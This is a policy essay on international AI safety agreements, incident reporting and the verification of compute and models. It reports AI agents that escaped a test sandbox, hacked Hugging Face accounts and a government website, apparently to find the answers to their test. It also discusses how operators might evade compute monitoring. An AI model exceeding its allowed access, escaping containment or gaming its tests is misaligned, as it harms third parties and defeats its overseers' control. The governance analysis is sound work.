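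So far both governments have kept their disputes separate from the talks. The Next Web reported that on 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on the models' outputs. The New York talks went ahead twelve days later. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The same day, when asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles but said that China and the United States were still in touch about the leaders' meeting (China News Service, 2026). Trump and Xi met three days later.

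This compares well with the Six-Party Talks, which the dispute over the Macau bank delayed for about a year. But China had other reasons to keep the meeting, since it was hosting the Shenzhen summit and working with the United States on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, with the disputes over chips and export controls still open. *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026), written by experts, describes September similarly, with new mechanisms in place and the hardest questions unaddressed.

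Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. China says that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Both positions separate safety from rivalry in principle, but each government suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage, and each has some evidence for its suspicion.

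China also does not want the bilateral dialogue to become the main forum. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). With that following, China needs an agreement with Washington less than the Soviet navy did in 1972.

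Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.

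## Small-group agreements on the risks of frontier models

Governments have tried agreements on frontier models among three different groups. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The United States also belongs to the network of government AI safety institutes that began work in 2024, but China does not. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, though six other countries and ten companies did. None of the three would have guaranteed an early warning in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

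| | Bletchley Declaration | Institutes' network | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | Nine countries and the EU | Six countries and ten companies at first |
| Main promise | Identify shared risks and study them together | Develop common ways of testing models | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, sharing of alerts |
| By when | No date, except for further summits | No date | No date |
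| Who checks | Nobody | Members compare one another's methods | National authorities, with some outside evaluators |
| Done so far | More summits and a scientific report | At least three joint tests and a guide for evaluators | More signatures |

### Bletchley and the summits after it

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories of its declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify common risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them and meet again. Each government remained free to choose its own policies, so there was nothing to verify. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading companies and agreed that governments should take part in testing new models.

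The most useful product of the summit was probably the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more definite promise. They would publish safety frameworks before the following summit, explaining when they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) all signed. Most had published something by the deadline, but several had not, and there was no agreed consequence for missing it.

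The summits then moved away from the risks of frontier models. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where organisations had to present their work on security threats in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the declaration, including China but not the United States or Britain. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the declaration did not mention the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The British government complained that the declaration did too little on national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation. India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

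Each host could redefine the series because the Bletchley signatories had created no permanent body or fixed agenda. The United States joined the broad group in 2023 even though China was invited, but stayed out in 2025, when China was willing to sign.

### The institutes' network

The narrower group has done more technical work. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025.

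The members' joint tests mainly check their testing methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on the same three sets of questions, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the three teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be.

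Test details such as the length of answer allowed can change a model's score. If the institute in London stops a model after 200 words and the one in Singapore allows 1,000, the model may fail a problem in the first test that it solves in the second. Governments that wanted to limit models' capabilities would first need tests that give the same result for the same model. NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent much of their fifteen years of troop talks disagreeing about who counted as a soldier. The institutes are trying to agree on how to measure models before anyone has proposed a limit.

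Later exercises dealt more directly with the dangers. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes institutes' tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and the Australian list of participants does not include the United States. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers a July 2025 exercise on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The exercise looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, according to the British institute, UK AISI (2026). They also issued a guide, NAAIMES (2026), for the outside evaluators that businesses and governments will need.

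The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so each institute has to negotiate with developers for permission to test unreleased ones. Even a good test shows only what a model can do, and the developer still decides how to contain it.

### What the Paris signatories promised

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 people at the Paris meeting, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omitted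 Sakana AI without explanation. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

In their firmest promise, developers committed to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Most public debate about AI concerns products already on sale, but this promise also covers the situation in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

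The other promises are looser. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company can argue that it already does enough. Governments and companies will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, but they named nobody to run the shared collection of results. They only recognised the value of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about them, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

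CeSIA, a French AI safety group, called the declaration weak. The criticism is right about the text, which sets no deadline. It also sets no common limits, so each company decides for itself when a model has become too dangerous to train further or release. The Seoul commitments of 2024 also left the limits to the companies, but they included a deadline.

A defender of the Paris Call can reply that it could grow from a small start. Three governments joined within a day, and the declaration remains open to others. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which would involve both the United States and China. Some older measures did grow this way. At Helsinki in 1975, states promised to give voluntary notice of military exercises, and at Stockholm in 1986 they made notice obligatory and added inspections.

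But the rivals had taken part since Helsinki, so only the obligations had to grow. The Paris signatories need stricter terms and more members at once, and pursuing one can hinder the other. Support for the REAIM texts on military AI fell when they became more concrete. Overlapping groups are another difficulty. Leaders from more than twenty countries issued a call for stronger human control of advanced AI on 21 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France was not among them, and France launched its own initiative seven weeks later.

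### Companies as parties

In the older cases, the negotiating governments owned the weapons. The Soviet military might hide tanks from NATO, but it could find out how many it had. Companies hold frontier models, keep the records of what the models did and employ the staff who understand them. A government that makes a promise to a rival about these models knows mainly what its companies have told it.

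It makes sense to have companies sign because they can act without waiting for a law, and even without their own government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when the US government did not join. But a company's signature is not a treaty obligation, and a new board can abandon it. The signatories also compete with Google and Meta, which did not sign, so a signatory that pauses a model risks losing customers to them. The governments that signed have limited power over this, because most of the strongest developers are based in the United States.

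Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Still, an alert system that relies on companies to report their own incidents may miss many of them.

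Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not. The US–China incident channel has the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

### Who would have heard about the July break-in

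OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and run the models as agents in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test. California says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

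The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The company detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face only about ten days after the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

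OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for weaknesses since May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. The warning that could have prevented the attack was therefore about events in May or June.

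OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed the Paris Call. If it had existed in July and its signatories had acted on it, OpenAI would have alerted Hugging Face, other developers and the signatory governments. Those governments would not have included the United States, where both companies are based. The text mentions "precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover the probing in May, but it says only that information should be "timely" and names no office to receive an alert. An alert system also cannot pass on what a company has not noticed or understood, which was part of the problem here.

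California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. At a hearing in August, an official from that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

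Arnold and Llerena explain that laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but it was doubtful that they met all of them. A company might also need to finish an investigation before it knows whether it has to report.

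Even if the law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the attack on the day it began, its report would not have been due until 26 July, five days after it told the public. A duty to report early signs would have helped much more. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, so a report within 15 days would have reached the state by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

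The United States and China did not agree on their incident channel until September. Even if it had existed in July, the US government could have passed on only what it knew, and no federal law on AI required OpenAI to tell it anything. In its public account, OpenAI (2026) described contacting Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other affected services, but no government.

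On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that holds health spending statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this after a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia is a close American ally and a member of the institutes' network, yet its prime minister's account of the incident came from a company. Before one government can use a channel to warn another, the company has to notice the incident and its own government has to learn of it. In 2026 the second step depended on the company's goodwill.

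### Allies first, or China from the start

The best argument for starting among allies is that useful incident reports contain dangerous details. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and until the maker repaired it, an exact account of the escape would have helped any hacker who read it. Governments will share such reports only with others they trust to keep them secret. Arnold and Llerena favour sharing among the United States and its close allies for a different reason, which is that allied governments will hold information that could help protect Americans. The EU, for example, will receive reports under its AI Act, which allows it to share them with outside countries under confidentiality agreements. Allies can also start sooner, without first settling disputes over chips and Taiwan.

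However, a group of friendly governments can still lack the important ones. Naím's case for small groups depended on picking the countries with the most influence on the problem, and the Paris Call lacks both the United States and China.

One reason to include China is that its companies make many of the most capable models that people can download and run themselves. Hugging Face used one, from Z.ai in Beijing, to analyse the July attack after American models refused to process the evidence. If the members write all the standards without China, its government will later have to either accept what its rivals have settled or reopen it, as Israel would if it joined the Middle East conference. American companies could also keep using China as an excuse for not slowing down.

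The Chinese developer Zhipu signed in Seoul, and its founder, Jie Tang, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual. That petition urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Signing a petition requires little of the signer, though, and neither signature shows what the Chinese government would accept.

Whether a small group should exclude China depends largely on what its members intend to share. Detailed reports on how agents escape are safer among allies at first. Testing methods are a weaker reason to exclude China, since the institutes already publish much of that work. China has to be included from the start in warnings that a runaway agent may be inside another country's network, because the network could be Chinese. These warnings need not explain how the agent escaped.

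On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A UN framework would bring in China and the many countries that have no frontier developers but could be hit by an escaped agent. The deadline will be hard to enforce, because the UN has nothing to impose on Washington or Beijing like the default limits that backed the Dayton deadline. A year is also very short for so many countries to reach agreement. The governments in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons took nine years just to ask for a draft.

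## What an AI agreement could verify

The kind of global framework with independent oversight that Guterres wants would need inspectors who can tell whether governments are keeping their promises. Inspectors will probably be able to check promises about large data centres within a few years, but nobody has a workable method for checking promises about the software in a weapon. The difficulty is only partly technical, because inspectors who can catch cheating also see things the inspected state wants to hide.

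### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. People usually attribute the lack of agreements to fear of secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, and they ask why states so seldom do.

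One argument is that an agreement has to let each side see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If catching cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even between governments that would both keep it.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers did limit battleships,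 which their spies could count.

The theory also fits North Korea's refusal of sampling in 2008. But a government that plans to cheat will complain that inspectors are spies too, so the complaint alone proves little. The trade-off can change over time. Coe and Vaynman note that Washington and Moscow failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in one round of talks but reached an agreement with inspections in a later one, once they judged the risk to their secrets to be smaller. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible.

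### A worked example

Suppose Aren and Borva, the two invented states, agree to stop building a type of missile. If Aren cheats and nobody notices, it gains 4. If Borva catches it, Aren loses 6. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

4 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 4 − 10*p*

This is negative when *p* is greater than 4/(4 + 6), or 40 per cent, so inspections that catch cheating half the time are enough to deter Aren.

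Now suppose that Aren would lose 5 from the secrets that inspections this thorough would reveal, and gain 3 from Borva's restraint. Signing would leave Aren worse off by 2, so it refuses, although it never meant to cheat. Borva may well take the refusal as a sign that Aren did mean to.

The agreement could still work if inspections revealed less. If inspectors could do the same job while revealing secrets worth only 2, Aren would gain 1 by signing. Borva could also use its satellites, so inspections could be less thorough and would probably reveal less. If the satellites would catch a cheat 25 per cent of the time, inspectors who independently caught 20 per cent would raise the total chance of detection to 40 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4).

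By contrast, a bigger gain from cheating would require better detection. If undetected cheating gained Aren 54, Borva would need a 90 per cent chance of catching it. This matters for AI because some people expect a lead in the technology to be decisive. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a government expecting a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

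Real governments do not know these numbers, and they have to decide politically how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls the test ban talks of early 1963, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

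### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a merchant ship. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe later distinguished two properties that matter, which are how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will also see many things unrelated to the inspection.

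Daley contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and stays where it is. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, they had similar trouble separating civilian from military spacecraft. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle because it could in principle reach another country's satellite, but the Americans regarded it as civilian.

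A technology that has civilian uses or is spread throughout the military, but not both, is often manageable. Nuclear fuel plants can supply power stations or bombs, but they are few and separate from other military work, so Argentina and Brazil could let each other's inspectors in. Armies use tanks everywhere, but civilians do not own them, so the CFE treaty's inspectors could count them. AI has both problems, but it depends on chips and buildings, which are physical objects, so some parts of it are easier to verify than others.

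### Data centres and chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, along with power and cooling on an industrial scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It argues that governments could track new chips because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

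Finding chips that a government has already hidden is harder, and how hard it is depends on the size of the site. The table gives size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | What is visible | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large industrial site | Usually; hiding it would be difficult but not impossible |
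| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Not from the outside |

The boundary at 10,000 rests largely on one study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain untraced even after further research.

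Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the limit. The proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them could complete 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days and 10²⁷ in a little over three years, though real runs are slower. A hidden site small enough to escape satellites could therefore easily break the lowest limit but would need years to break the highest. Even the highest limit will become less effective as better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing.

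*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor any group of 16 or more H100 chips, or about two servers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites cannot find two servers, so the treaty would depend on honest declarations, spies and whistleblowers.

Inspectors could visit declared sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites experts who think the strictest inspections, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

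### Training runs

A data centre's location does not show what it is used for, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The draft treaty would slow the connections between chips, so that they could still run existing models but could not easily train large new ones. Other proposals would leave the chips unchanged and check the operator's account of how it used them.

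*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents the most detailed recent design. It would put a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a *hash* of everything that passes, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.

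If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks of this kind have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The inspected state can also watch the line that carries the hashes to confirm that it carries nothing else. In terms of the example, the method raises the chance of detection while keeping the loss of secrets low.

The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. It is meant to stop the operator of a secret training run from getting the results out through the cables, but it would not directly stop the run. It works only if guards make sure that there are no other cables and that nobody carries the model out. It is no use at a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

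Researchers have also tried measuring chips' electricity use, which an inspector could do without touching the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some in which the operator had hidden training inside ordinary service to customers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but help more when inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

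Two companies have begun larger pilots, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a system of network taps and reruns on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. It will publish failures as well as successes. Amodo is describing its own field and gives no results for either pilot. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support such tools, in an open letter quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

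The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown that such a system can withstand a hostile government at the scale of a real data centre.

Daley notes that even narrow compliance reports, taken as a series, may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to ask for more data. Inspectors also need to detect violations quickly. If they discover a banned run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the information is still useful, but it comes too late to prevent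 the violation.

### A model's weights and tests

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A government might promise that its companies will not release a model that can help make a biological weapon. To check this, an inspector needs access to the model, which the developer wants to protect. The inspector also has reason to keep the test secret, because a good test may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass.

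*Confidential computing* offers a partial answer. A chip runs a program on data that neither the chip's owner nor the other party can read, and both receive only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on one another's private data.

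This was a trial among willing partners. Harack thinks the technique is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the United States or China, since its designers did not build it to resist a great power. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard, but nobody has built one.

Testing an AI model also reveals less than inspecting a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model. A model that passes a test may behave differently with more computing time or further training, and the result gives no information about other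 models the developer has not shown.

### A weapon's software

If two armies agreed that a person must approve every drone strike, either could remove the approval step from thousands of drones overnight with a software update, and the drones would look the same. An inspector would have to read the code, and would then know how the drones find targets and how to fool them. The inspected army could change the code the next day. Cheating would be hard to detect and inspections would reveal important secrets, which is close to the worst case in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

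Armies could also hash a record of each human approval and open the records after a disputed strike. A rival would still have to trust that the records covered every strike and that the person approving each one had time to think.

States have sometimes kept to arms limits without inspectors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that states can verify compliance with their own intelligence, and that simple rules such as "no gas" work best because everyone knows what they mean. They also argue that armies in wartime hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. But this restraint depends on the enemy noticing a breach, as soldiers notice gas. Rules about visible effects, such as a ban on interfering with a rival's nuclear command systems, are therefore more promising than rules about what happens inside an AI system.

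### What two data sets can tell

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they had. Some gave an independent body the right to check, some required states only to report on themselves, and some only let the parties raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight of any kind.

Wan and colleagues regard the missing oversight as a political choice that leaves treaties fragile. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that some treaties may lack formal checks because states that can watch each other from outside have little need for them. The treaty count is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It also gives minor and major treaties the same weight, and the team did the work at a two-day event.

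They also say that the 1990s brought 17 new agreements with independent verification and the 2000s brought none. The count for the 2000s looks too low. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty that requires them to accept IAEA inspections and the additional protocol. The team may have left it out because the IAEA was already inspecting these countries under the NPT. The broader decline is real, though. New START, the last treaty with inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

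In the other data set, Nelson's, broader agreements lasted longer. She argues that negotiators keep agreements narrow to finish quickly, and that narrow agreements hold up poorly when circumstances change. She attributes the CFE treaty's durability to its intrusive confidence-building measures.

That example now looks weak, since Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty when she wrote in 2013 and has since left. States with better relations may also be more likely to sign broad agreements, in which case those relations, rather than the breadth of the agreements, would explain why the agreements last. India and Pakistan's narrow pledge on nuclear sites is a clear exception to the pattern. Her data end in 2010 and include nothing like AI, so they are at most a reason to expand a narrow AI agreement once it works.

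### Measures that need no inspectors

Some measures work without verification because a state gains little by breaking them. In the worked example, if a state gains nothing from undetected cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 40 per cent to zero. A hotline comes close to this case because it does not restrict either side. Notices of missile tests are similar, and the other side's radar will often show whether they were accurate.

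Notices of military exercises with autonomous systems and alerts about escaped AI agents do not require access to a data centre or a model. They can stop a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, if one side sends them and the other reads them.

Daley goes a step further and suggests that the United States and China declare very large training runs in advance, without limiting them. This would make surprises less likely while letting each country keep developing AI. The declarations would need some checking, because a government might gain from hiding its most important run. If they were voluntary and unchecked, a rival would still learn about the runs a government is willing to reveal, but could not treat silence as proof that nothing was happening.

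Alerts about accidents have a similar weakness. A government that had deliberately broken into a rival's network could call the hotline and blame a runaway agent. The rival could not easily disprove this, and if it believed the claim, it might lose hours it needed to respond. A government could therefore gain from sending a false alert, even though a hotline costs nothing to keep. The rival would want some evidence with the call, such as the agent's logs or a way to shut it down, but the caller may be reluctant to hand over either.
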